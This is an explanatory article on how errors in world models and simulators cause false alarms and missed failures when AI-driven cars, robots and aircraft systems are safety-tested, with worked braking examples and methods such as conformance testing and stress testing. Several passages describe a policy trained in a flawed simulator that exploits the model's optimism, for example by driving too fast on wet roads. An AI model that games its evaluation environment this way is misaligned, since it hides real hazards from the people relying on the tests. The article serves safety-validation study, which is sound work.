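# How errors in a world model create false AI failures and hide real ones

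## World models, and the two ways they can mislead a safety check

Before an AI system drives a car, flies an aircraft or moves a robot arm near people, its developers want evidence that it will not hurt anyone. The AI system being checked is called the system under test. Much of the evidence comes from a world model, which describes the system's surroundings and predicts what follows each of its actions. A world model can be a set of equations, a driving simulator, or a neural network that generates video of what a robot's cameras would see. If the world model is wrong, it can produce failures that could never happen in reality and miss failures that could.

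### Why developers do not just test in the real world

The obvious alternative is to run the system in the real world and count the accidents, but for rare accidents this takes an impractical amount of running. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, takes this figure from a RAND Corporation report. If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1.09 in 100 million, that chance drops to 5 percent at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need roughly twelve and a half years to drive that far.

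That is the easiest case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concludes that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. The robotaxi operator Waymo had logged nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by early 2026, compared with billions of miles in virtual worlds, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. But a bigger fleet only helps so much, because the software keeps changing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software change can require fresh evidence, and that road tests expose other road users to the failures that testers are looking for.

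For robots in homes and workshops, the danger of real-world testing is a bigger obstacle than the mileage. It would be unsafe to heat a stove and wait to see whether a robot puts a piece of plastic on it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives this example and describes safety tests on real hardware as often infeasible.

### What a proof and a test have in common

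*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes AI should give quantitative safety guarantees instead of relying on tests. Researchers dispute whether this is possible for advanced AI, but the proposal offers a useful way to divide any safety check into three parts, which are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

A safety specification states precisely what must never happen, or what must always hold, such as "the car stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian". Checking the system's outputs against it also requires a world model. For example, whether a command to steer three degrees left is safe depends on the pedestrian's position and the car's response, which the world model supplies. The verifier then produces the guarantee, which in the strictest case is a proof that no behaviour the world model allows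 violates the specification.

A world model can describe things other than physical objects. For an AI system that translates code from one programming language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a world model that consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Their world model for a self-driving car is much larger. It covers other vehicles, spatial constraints, weather, and people's behaviour, with some parts written by experts and others learned from data. They also ask for run-time monitors in the car, which compare what the system observes in operation with the model's assumptions and switch the system to a safe mode when the two diverge.

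Testing in simulation uses the first two parts unchanged. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a test as a system, an environment and a safety property. The tester, or more often a search program, disturbs the environment with events such as a gust of wind, a sensor glitch or a pedestrian stepping out. The simulation turns a whole sequence of disturbances, x, into a run, f(x), which is everything that happens from start to finish. The tester then checks the run against the specification. A run that violates the specification is a counterexample, and an automated search for counterexamples is called falsification.

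The lecture slides *STL Falsification* put the two tasks next to each other, and in plain words they come to this:

- Proof: show that for every x, the run f(x) satisfies the specification.
- Falsification: find one x for which the run f(x) violates it.

Both lines use the same f and the same specification, but they differ in how much of f the check covers. A proof covers every run, while a test campaign covers a finite number of them. Corso and colleagues note that testers deem a system safe if they find no failure after exploring the disturbances adequately, though deciding how much is adequate is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues put tests and proofs on a single scale of verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1, automated search for bad inputs at 4 and 5, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at 9, and a proof short enough for a human to check at 10.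 They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

Most searches also need a measure of how close a run came to failing, because nearly all blind samples are wasted when failures are rare. This measure, the safety margin, is negative when the run violates the specification. For example, Corso and colleagues use a rule that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The margin at any moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the run's margin is the smallest margin at any moment in the run. If the planes are 300 feet apart horizontally and 140 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the two numbers are −200 and 40, so the run passes with a margin of 40 feet.

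Suppose the altitudes in the model were off by 50 feet, and the real vertical distance would have been 90 feet. The margin becomes −10, so a run that passed in the model would be a near-collision in the air. A proof that relied on the same altitudes would also have counted this run as safe.

### Equations, simulators and learned models

World models come in roughly three kinds, and an engineer is much more likely to notice a mistake like the altitude error with some than with others.

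The oldest kind is a formal model that engineers write by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers for aeroplanes, where people know or can control the operating environment well enough to write it down. Such a model might calculate an aeroplane's next position as its present position plus its velocity times the time step, with the wind as an unknown between stated limits. Anyone can read those limits and object to them. But nobody knows how to write such equations for a crowd or an economy.

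A simulator is a program that steps a whole scene forward and produces what the system's sensors would pick up. In CARLA, a standard simulator for driving research, the driving software receives artificial camera images and returns steering and braking commands. CARLA then moves the car and draws the next images. People still build the scene by hand, object by object, which is slow. For robots, the Gemini Robotics Team describes months of expert work just to make simulated images look enough like real ones.

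A learned world model is trained on data instead of built by hand. The Gemini Robotics Team took Veo, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given the current view from four cameras and a sequence of planned robot poses, it generates the images those cameras would show next. The team could then use the generated video to test a policy, which is the rule, usually a trained network, by which a robot or agent chooses its actions. The policy chooses actions based on the generated images, and the model generates the next images from those actions. After eight seconds, a human evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure. In WorldGym, one of the systems described in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another AI model does the marking, so the scoring can also introduce errors.

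Learned models are attractive because they can produce scenes nobody has staged or recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can generate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. These are also the scenes for which Waymo has the least real driving to compare with the simulation. Learned models can also be combined with conventional simulators. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, in which a learned model generates the car's sensor data while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

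Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked, from 0 to 5, and a trained black-box simulator gets a 1. Hand-written models come out at 4 or 5. The reason is easy to see: a learned model has no list of assumptions to read, and its output looks equally convincing where it is right and where it is wrong. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford, conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging such a model for safety-critical use. (They reserve the term "world model" for learned systems. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to equations and simulators as well.)

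### Where the model and the world come apart

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between what happens in the world model and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Part of this gap is deliberate. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test's environment as everything in the universe except the system under test, and notes that testers keep only a fraction of it because simulating more takes more computing time.

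A world model can be wrong about the parts of the world it includes. Its sensing can be wrong because real sensors are noisy and delayed, and rendered images tend to get reflections, refraction and textures wrong. Its dynamics, meaning how things move and respond to force, can also be wrong. Birchler and colleagues mention motor torque and gear backlash, the small slack between the teeth of two gears, and Zhang and colleagues add weather and wear.

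Timing errors are easy to overlook because they don't show in a picture of the scene. At 20 metres a second, a car travels two metres during a tenth-of-a-second delay that the model leaves out, and the pedestrian rule above requires only two and a half metres.

Other actors are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general AI. Human behaviour also changes. If drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, a traffic model that was right last year is now out of date, and so is a safety record based on real miles. A model also omits some events altogether. If a simulator contains no elephants, no number of runs will show how the car responds to one.

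Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and its conditions, the other actors, perception, localization (the car's estimate of where it is), actuation, and the control computer with its software. For example, a real control computer can process simulated images, and a real car can brake for virtual traffic. It is therefore useful to ask which components a test simulated and whether the failure in question involves them.

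Most discrepancies do no harm. If the markings on a simulated road are a slightly different shade from the real ones, the error may not matter at all. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) treats a model as valid when the quantity someone cares about falls within a tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance set by the intended use. For a safety check, that quantity is the verdict. In the aircraft example, an altitude error of 50 feet reversed the verdict, but an error of 30 feet would not have.

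### False alarms and false confidence

Any given situation either ends in a failure or does not, in the model and in reality, which makes four outcomes.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in the model** | Real failure, found | Spurious failure ("false alarm") |
| **Passes in the model** | Missed failure ("false confidence") | Real pass |

A spurious failure is a counterexample that occurs in the world model but cannot occur in reality, while a missed failure can occur in reality but does not appear in the world model. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these "false alarms" and "false confidence" in driving tests. A false alarm leads engineers to try to repair a defect that exists only in the simulator, and false confidence leads them to release a defective car.

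Zhang and colleagues describe a missed failure that is particularly hard to catch. Suppose a learned model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car that learns to drive inside this model may learn to go too fast on wet roads, and if its developers test it in the same model, it will score well. More test runs would not reveal the problem, because they would also understate the risk. The usual way to find out which box of the table a result belongs in is replay, which means running the test again outside the model that produced it, on the real system or in another simulator.

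Modellers can deliberately favour one error over the other. An over-approximation is a world model that allows every real behaviour and some unreal ones, so it can produce spurious failures but can't hide real ones. An under-approximation allows only real behaviours, but not all of them, so it can hide real failures but can't produce spurious ones. For example, a simulated pedestrian who may move in any direction at any speed up to a sprint is an over-approximation of nearly everybody. A car that is safe around this imaginary person is safe around the real ones, though it may have to drive very cautiously. A library of recorded pedestrians is an under-approximation, since every movement in it happened but countless possible ones are absent.

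Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation where it is feasible, but most working models are neither over-approximations nor under-approximations. The same simulator can hide real failures by giving a car better brakes than it has or leaving out the child behind a parked van, and create false ones by rendering shadows so badly that the perception software sees obstacles no real camera would show. It makes both errors whether the person using it is trying to prove the car safe or trying to make it crash.

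## What remains of a proof and of a counterexample when the model is wrong

Results from a wrong model can still be useful, depending on which way the model errs and by how much. The example of a car braking for an obstacle is enough to work out the rules.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when it starts to brake. At a constant deceleration a, a car with speed v stops in v²/2a metres, which here is 112.5/a. On the real road the deceleration could be anything from 5 to 8 m/s², depending on the surface, the tyres and the load, so the car stops between 14.1 and 22.5 metres from where it started braking. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

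### Errors in one direction

An over-approximation is a model that allows every run that can really happen, and possibly others. A proof about all of its runs therefore holds for every real run, but a counterexample may be a run that can't happen. An under-approximation allows only runs that can really happen, so its counterexamples are real, but a proof doesn't cover any real runs the model omits. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, a 2003 article by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues on checking hardware designs, gives the same two rules and describes both kinds of approximation as keeping the error one-sided.

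Three models of the braking car show how this works out.

| Deceleration in the model (m/s²) | Obstacle at | In the model | On the road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 4 to 9 | 30 m | Stops within 28.1 m | Stops within 22.5 m | Valid proof |
| Anything from 4 to 9 | 25 m | Can hit it | Stops within 22.5 m | Spurious failure |
| Always 6 | 18 m | Hits it (needs 18.75 m) | Can hit it | Real failure |
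| Always 7 | 18 m | Stops in 16.1 m | Can hit it | Missed failure |

The model with the range from 4 to 9 is an over-approximation. Its collision at 25 metres occurs only at decelerations below 4.5, which the real car never has. The other two models each contain one real deceleration and leave out the rest, so they are under-approximations. The collision at a deceleration of 6 is real because the car sometimes brakes at 6. The pass at 7 is also real, but we can't infer from it what happens when the car brakes at 5.

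This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate, though whether anyone can do that for a city street is disputed. The rule for proofs works for specifications about every run, such as "the car never hits the obstacle". It can fail for a requirement that some escape always exists, such as "the car can always reach the hard shoulder", because an over-approximation may include an escape route that reality lacks.

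An engineer can sometimes get a valid proof from a single number by choosing the worst one. A model that fixes braking at 5 m/s² is an under-approximation, but no real car in the example needs more than the 22.5 metres it predicts, so a pass at 23 metres also holds for the real cars. This depends on knowing that weaker braking is always worse, which isn't true of the car in front when another driver is following it. Suppose the following driver is also doing 15 m/s, takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², covering 37.5 metres. If the car in front also brakes at 5 m/s², a gap of 15 metres is enough to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 23.4 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, the supposedly cautious model therefore misses a rear-end collision.

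### Errors in both directions

Most simulators err both ways. Suppose real decelerations run from 5 to 6.5 on wet roads and from 6.5 to 8 on dry ones, and a simulator uses 4 for wet and 9 for dry. On a wet road with an obstacle at 25 metres, the simulated car crashes, while the real one always stops in time. On a dry road with an obstacle at 15 metres, the simulated car stops in 12.5 metres, while the real one may need 17.3 metres. Here the sets M and R have no braking run in common, so neither a proof nor a counterexample carries over by logic alone.

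The usual tools put engineers in this position. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that if a simple model allowed a range of behaviours, engineers could check whether that range includes everything the detailed model does. But they write that industrial design tools rarely support such models. Engineers instead build a series of increasingly accurate deterministic models, each of which produces one fixed output for a given input. The outputs of two such models nearly always differ, so it is more useful to measure how far apart they are.

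### How much error a margin can absorb

The safety margin in the braking example is the distance left between the stopped car and the obstacle, or minus the extra distance the car would have needed. Suppose that in the same test the real run never strays from the modelled run by more than e. Then the real margin lies within e of the modelled one, and three cases follow:

- If the modelled margin is above e, the real run is safe.
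- If it is below −e, the real run fails.
- If it is anywhere in between, the model cannot settle the matter.

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) prove a more general form of the safe case in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*. It applies to any score that can change only a little when the run changes a little. For the standard safety margin, if the distance between two runs is measured as their widest separation at any moment, a modelled margin of at least c guarantees a real margin of at least c − e.

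With the model fixed at 6, the modelled car stops in 18.75 metres. Real cars stop in 14.1 to 22.5 metres. The gap between a real car and the modelled one is largest once both have stopped, so e is 4.7 metres. With the obstacle at 25 metres, the modelled margin is 6.25 metres and the real car is safe. At 14 metres, the margin is −4.75 and the real car hits the obstacle even with its best braking. At 18 metres, the margin is −0.75 and the rule doesn't determine whether the real car hits the obstacle.

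That last result is consistent with the table, which lists the same collision as a real failure because we know that 6 is a possible deceleration, so the real car *can* hit an obstacle at 18 metres. The margin rule is for predicting whether the car *will* hit it in a given test, which depends on how well it brakes that day. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that one simulated test case can produce several different runs on a test track, because testers have less control there. So e has to cover the variation between real runs as well as any steady error in the model.

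The rule also ignores the direction of the model's error. The model is off by at most 3.75 metres in the dangerous direction, but e is set by the larger error in the harmless direction. At 23 metres the modelled margin is 4.25 metres, so the rule leaves the result undecided, although the real car always stops in time.

Proofs and tests both need a margin larger than e, the possible model error. A proof that every modelled run stops short of the obstacle by more than e also holds on the road, but a proof that leaves the distance unspecified may not. Similarly, a single simulated run that passes by more than e would also pass in reality. In the earlier aircraft example, the margin is 40 feet and the error could be 50, so the result is undecided.

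### Measuring the difference between model and reality

Engineers call the closeness of two systems their conformance. In the deterministic version that Qin and colleagues start from, two systems conform to within e if their outputs differ by at most e whenever they receive the same input. This must hold for every possible input, and nobody can test them all.

Abbas and colleagues therefore treat this as another falsification problem. They give the model and the implementation the same starting conditions and inputs, and a search program looks for the pair of runs that differ most. If it finds a pair further apart than a trial value of e, they raise the value. Otherwise they lower it, until they reach the smallest value for which the search finds no such pair. Real hardware reacts late, so they count two runs as close if each comes within e of the other at some moment inside a short window.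 They call the method "best effort", with guarantees that are only probabilistic. In one example, a fuel controller for a car engine, the "implementation" was a detailed textbook model with look-up tables, so they could run it as often as they liked.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why engineers who can run the real system often enough to measure e don't simply test it against the specification. Engineers may know too little about the inner workings of a bought-in component to check it formally, parts of a specification often exist only in plain language, and complex systems do many things no specification mentions. Qin and colleagues add that someone who already has many simulated runs needs only a few paired runs to carry the results over to a changed system.

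Qin and colleagues estimate e with a method called conformal prediction. They make k paired runs and sort the distances between the members of each pair from smallest to largest. They then set e to the distance at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, which a fresh pair will exceed with probability at most δ. With 50 pairs and δ at 5 percent, that is position 49, the second-largest distance. For a simple simulated car moving on a plane, 50 pairs gave an e of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71. When they checked these values against 1,000 fresh pairs, 98.7 percent of the distances fell within the first and 95.2 percent within the second.

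The two allowances then add up. If all but 5 percent of modelled runs keep a margin of at least 1 metre, and all but 5 percent of pairs differ by less than 0.7 metres, then at least 90 percent of real runs keep a margin of 0.3 metres or more. More simulation can shrink the first 5 percent, but shrinking the second takes more real runs. If δ is one in a million, the formula gives a finite e only when k is at least 999,999, since otherwise the position it selects lies beyond the end of the list. Each pair includes a run of the real system, so this requires about a million real runs, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

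The estimate of e is also reliable only for the conditions covered by the runs used to make it. Suppose engineers compare the model fixed at 7 with the real car on dry days only. The real car stops in 14.1 to 17.3 metres and the model in 16.1, so they conclude that e is 2 metres. In the model, the car stops 2.9 metres short of an obstacle at 19 metres. This margin is larger than e, so they declare the car safe there. Their estimate is correct for dry days, but on a wet road the car needs up to 22.5 metres to stop and can hit the obstacle.

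Qin and colleagues also offer a stricter definition for inputs whose distribution nobody knows, such as those an attacker might choose. It requires a bound on the worst difference over all inputs. They estimate this bound by testing a grid of inputs and adding an allowance for how quickly the difference could grow between grid points. But they estimate that rate from samples too, so they could still miss a narrow patch of black ice between two grid points.

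Conformance can also mean that two systems satisfy the same specifications, even if their individual runs differ. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues, 2020) develops a statistical test for a probabilistic version of this and applies it to full and simplified models of a Toyota powertrain, among other systems. If a model conforms to the real system in this sense, its failure rate applies to the real system, but a particular failure found in the model may not. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a specification with nearly equal probability while behaving completely differently. For example, a simulated car might crash in 1 percent of runs, all of them in rain, while the real car crashes in 1 percent of runs, all of them at night in dry weather. The simulator would give the right crash rate, but all of its crashes would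 be spurious and it would miss all the real ones.

### Small errors over long runs

Many safety claims are about probabilities, such as the chance of a crash on a given trip. One rule for such claims needs no margin. Suppose a run has H steps, and at each step the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most e in total variation. This means that the model's probability for any event at that step differs from the real one by at most e. Then the model's probability of failure over the whole run is wrong by at most H times e.

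To see why, suppose the model and the world run side by side from the same start. If their probabilities for the next step differ by at most e, we can pair their random draws so that both go to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. As long as they match, the car receives the same observations in both and makes the same choices. The chance that they separate within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, which is at most H × e. Runs that never separate get the same verdict, so only runs that separate can make the two failure probabilities differ.

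This bound is useful for short runs and common failures. A robot task that lasts eight seconds at ten steps a second has an H of 80, so if e is 0.001, the model's failure probability is off by at most 0.08. If the robot fails 30 percent of the time in the model, its real failure rate is between 22 and 38 percent.

A ten-minute drive at the same step rate has 6,000 steps, so the bound H × e is 6. That is uninformative, because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. Even the sharper bound, 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, is 0.998.

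The problem is far worse for rare failures. At 25 miles an hour and ten steps a second, a mile takes 1,440 steps. For the bound over one mile to be no larger than the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, e would have to be below about 8 in a trillion. Even if an engineer could recognise every wrong step on sight, she would have to watch about 400 billion steps without seeing one to show with 95 percent confidence that wrong steps are this rare. That is 275 million miles of driving, the same distance that road testing alone would need.

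The bound assumes that every error matters, although most do not. But e and H alone are not enough to derive a tighter one. Suppose a model is perfect except that it omits a fatal event that has probability e at each step. The failure probability over H steps is then zero in the model and 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ in reality. To get a tighter bound, an engineer has to know something about which errors are harmless, and a learned model gives little information about that.

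The same model error limits what both proofs and tests can show about real failures. Suppose this error, He, is 0.001 for some task. One team proves that the failure probability in the model is at most one in a billion. Another team simulates a million runs, sees no failure, and concludes with 95 percent confidence that the probability in the model is below 3 in a million. The proved bound is 3,000 times lower. On the road, however, the first team can claim a failure probability of at most 0.001000001, and the second can claim at most 0.001003, still with 95 percent confidence. The proof is still mathematically valid, but its bound on real failures is only about 0.3 percent lower than the one from simulation.

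Total variation can also greatly overstate a model's error. If a model always brakes at exactly 7 and the real car always brakes at exactly 7.01, their stopping distances differ by about 2 centimetres. But the two never produce the same result, so e is 1 and the bound is useless. The margin rule works well for this car. Qin and colleagues use a similar example, two systems a constant distance apart, to argue against comparing probability distributions at all.

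### Using false alarms to repair the model

A spurious failure contains information about what is wrong with the model, and software and chip designers have a systematic way to use that information to correct it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a procedure that starts with a crude over-approximation and makes it more precise only where a spurious failure shows the need.

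Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification is that the light always turns red again. To make the model smaller, they merge green and yellow into one state called "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" leads to "go", so the simplified light can stay there forever. That violates the specification, but no real light of this design could do it. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the false alarm.

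For a system too large to check directly, the steps are these:

1. Group the system's states so that the groups form a much smaller model. One group leads to another if any state in the first leads to any state in the second, so the small model keeps every real behaviour and adds some.
2. Check the small model. If it satisfies the specification, so does the full system, and the work is done.
3. If there is a counterexample, follow it through the full system. Begin with all the starting states in its first group, work out which states in the next group they can reach, and continue. If some states survive to the end, the failure is real.
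4. If none are left at some group, the failure is spurious. Split the group just before it, so that the states the system can actually reach there are separate from those that made the next move look possible. Then go back to step 2.

Another example has twelve states in four groups of three. The small model contains a path through all four groups. In the full system, the only reachable state in the third group is state 9, and the system can't continue from there. The fourth group looked reachable because state 7, also in the third group, leads to it, but the system never enters state 7. Putting states 7 and 9 in different groups removes the false path.

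The procedure always ends, because each repair splits a group of states into smaller nonempty groups and there are only finitely many states. So for the specifications the method covers, it produces either a proof or a real counterexample. Clarke and colleagues used it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two other leading checkers had failed to verify. After three repairs, it found a previously unknown bug.

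Later work has extended the procedure to many other formal systems. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) applies it to models with probabilities, and its algorithm again compares each counterexample with an exact model.

For ordinary programs, *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a version that removes a false path by adding predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the program's variables, for the small model to track. If the full system has infinitely many states, the argument that the procedure must end no longer works. But *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves that any verdict an idealized version returns is still correct.

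All of this depends on step 3, where the full system is itself a formal object, so the computer can work out every state it could reach. If none of those states produces the failure, the failure is impossible, but that result applies only to the description of the system. In the Fujitsu case, the "full system" was about 9,500 lines of code, translated from a version that engineers had already simplified by hand from some 61,500 lines. The check did not establish whether that code matched the finished chip.

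For a car, the closest thing to step 3 is replaying the counterexample on a real road. A single crash confirms it, but a pass shows only that the car didn't crash that time, since nobody can try every road surface and tyre temperature that fits the test.

The repair in step 4 is riskier too, because trimming a physical model to fit observations can remove a real behaviour, which splitting a group in software never does. Take the model that allows decelerations from 4 to 9 and produces a spurious collision at 25 metres. An engineer brakes the real car 50 times, never sees a deceleration below 5.3, and narrows the model to between 5.3 and 9. The false alarm disappears, but the model is no longer an over-approximation. The engineer can now use it to prove that the car stops for an obstacle at 22 metres, because at 5.3 the car needs only 21.2, yet a real car braking at 5 would hit the obstacle.

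Missed failures never start the procedure, because they produce no counterexample to follow. Clarke and colleagues can ignore this because their small model contains every behaviour of the full system by construction, but a driving simulator has no such guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes conformance testing to link formal models to physical behaviour, because observed violations reveal where the assumptions are wrong. Such testing can catch an error that no simulated crash would point to, but only if someone does a real run in which the error appears. With the model fixed at 7 and an obstacle at 18 metres, the simulator produces no crash to replay, and the engineers learn of the problem only if they happen to brake on a wet road.

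## How searching for failures changes the share that are real

A simulator that errs in both directions reports both real and false failures, and misses some real ones. The arithmetic doctors use for screening tests gives the size of each group.

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 driving scenarios at random, and the car would really fail in 10 of them. The simulator shows 8 of those failures and records the other 2 as passes. It also wrongly shows a failure in 0.5 percent of the 9,990 harmless scenarios, which is about 50. Of the 58 reported failures, only 8 (14 percent) are real. Most are false because there are about a thousand harmless scenarios for every dangerous one, so even a low error rate on the harmless ones produces more false failures than real ones.

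Changing one rate at a time shows which of them matters most.

| | Real failures found | False alarms | Share real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 50 | 14% | 2 |
| Simulator shows every real failure | 10 | 50 | 17% | 0 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.05% | 8 | 5 | 62% | 2 |
| 100 scenarios really fail, not 10 | 80 | 50 | 62% | 20 |
| 1 scenario really fails, not 10 | 0.8 on average | 50 | 2% | 0.2 on average |

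Let p be the fraction of scenarios that really fail, d the fraction of those failures that the simulator shows, and f its false-alarm rate. The ratio of real to spurious failures is then pd / ((1 − p)f). Raising d from 0.8 to 1 improves this ratio by only a quarter, while cutting f to a tenth of its value improves it tenfold. But f has no effect on the number of missed failures.

A good system eventually reaches the situation in the last row. If the engineers repair all 8 real failures they found and rerun the campaign, the simulator will report about 50 failures, none of them real, and the 2 real failures it missed will remain.

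A list of failures can still be useful when only 14 percent of them are real. Replaying all 58 scenarios on a test track would reveal 8 real failures, if each of those reproduces. A random selection of 58 scenarios would have about a 6 percent chance of including even one.

### Looking for the worst run

Those shares hold for scenarios drawn at random. Falsification instead looks for the run with the lowest safety margin in the model. This modelled margin is the real margin plus the model's error. A run can have the lowest modelled margin because it really is dangerous or because the model underestimates its margin, and usually both contribute.

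Suppose real margins average 15 metres with a standard deviation of 4, and the model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, modelled margins have a standard deviation of 5. The worst of 10,000 runs will typically be about 3.85 standard deviations below average, at roughly −4.3 metres, which is a crash. Errors account for 9/25 of the variance in modelled margins, so on average they also account for 9/25 of this run's shortfall from the 15-metre average, or about 7 metres. The real car would therefore stop nearly 3 metres short of the obstacle on average, and there is about a 13 percent chance that the crash is real.

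That is still better than a random sample from the same model, where about 4 percent of the failures would be real. The search helps here because bell-shaped errors are very rarely large, so a worse crash in the model is more likely to be real.

Simulators can also have very large glitches. Suppose that in one scenario in a thousand, the simulator draws a wall that isn't there, which reduces the modelled margin by 30 metres. About 10 of the 10,000 runs then have modelled margins of around −15 metres, far below all the others, although nearly all of them are ordinary drives in reality. A search for the lowest margin will return one of these runs every time. If it then looks for more failures near the first, it can fill the whole list with variations on a single glitch.

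Training a policy in the model selects for the opposite kind of error, because it keeps any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that does so only because the model predicts better outcomes than would really happen. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a car that learns to go too fast on wet roads. In the simulator that fixes braking at 7 m/s², a policy rewarded for saving time may learn to start braking from 15 m/s only 17 metres before a stop line. On a wet road, the real car can overshoot the line by 5.5 metres.

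Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but still unsafe for optimising them if a policy can exploit it. This makes sense because ranking compares a few finished policies, while optimisation tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that score best. The survey doesn't report how often this happens.

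The two effects don't cancel out. If the developers search the same simulator for failures after training, they will find the places where it is too pessimistic but miss the overshoot at the stop line, because in the simulator the car stops in time.

### Making the search prefer likely failures

A search with complete freedom can nearly always cause a crash. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, but engineers learn very little from that crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure instead of the worst one.

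Their method treats the search as a game. At each time step, the search program influences the disturbances, such as a pilot's turn or change of climb rate. The simulator returns the probability of what happened, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one. The program's score is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, plus a bonus if the run ends in failure, or minus the miss distance if it doesn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs, the most likely one scores highest. The program improves by trial and error, spending more of its runs on promising early choices while still testing some it has rarely tried.

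Lee and colleagues searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US radar data and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In ordinary random simulation, a different prototype had about 2 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. Comparing these rates overstates the benefit of searching, because each of the 100 situations got 2,000 search iterations and each random encounter got one run. The search also gave the developers detailed cases to study. In one, the two planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction.

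In that case, the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise. The near collision might not happen if real pilots respond sooner, and if some pilots ignore the instruction, they could cause collisions that this search could not find.

Rewarding likelihood reduces the number of spurious failures that come from far-fetched disturbances, but not the number that come from a simulator responding wrongly to ordinary ones. If the simulator produces a nonexistent wall whenever the evening sun is low, the search will rate the resulting failure as very likely, because low evening sun is common.

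Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs a new system and an older one in the same simulated environment and looks for scenarios in which only the new one fails. They intended it for comparing software versions. It should also remove failures that a glitch causes in both systems, though it would remove any real failures they share too. The basic method is still in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to systems at sea.

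### Starting in a cheap simulator and finishing in an accurate one

Searches need thousands of runs, and Birchler and colleagues point out that low-compute simulations tend to produce less realistic behaviour. Multi-fidelity search looks for failures mostly in a low-compute simulator and uses an accurate one to check and adjust what it finds.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, start with a failure from a faster, less accurate simulator and work backwards. They start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of that run, when the car is about to crash, and let the search program look for a failure from there. Once it finds one, they move the starting point four steps earlier and repeat, until the program can produce the failure from the beginning of the run. The program can depart from the original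 run, so it can find a real failure that is similar to the original but not identical. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, they reject the original failure as spurious. They reject many spurious failures early, while the runs are still short, which takes little computation.

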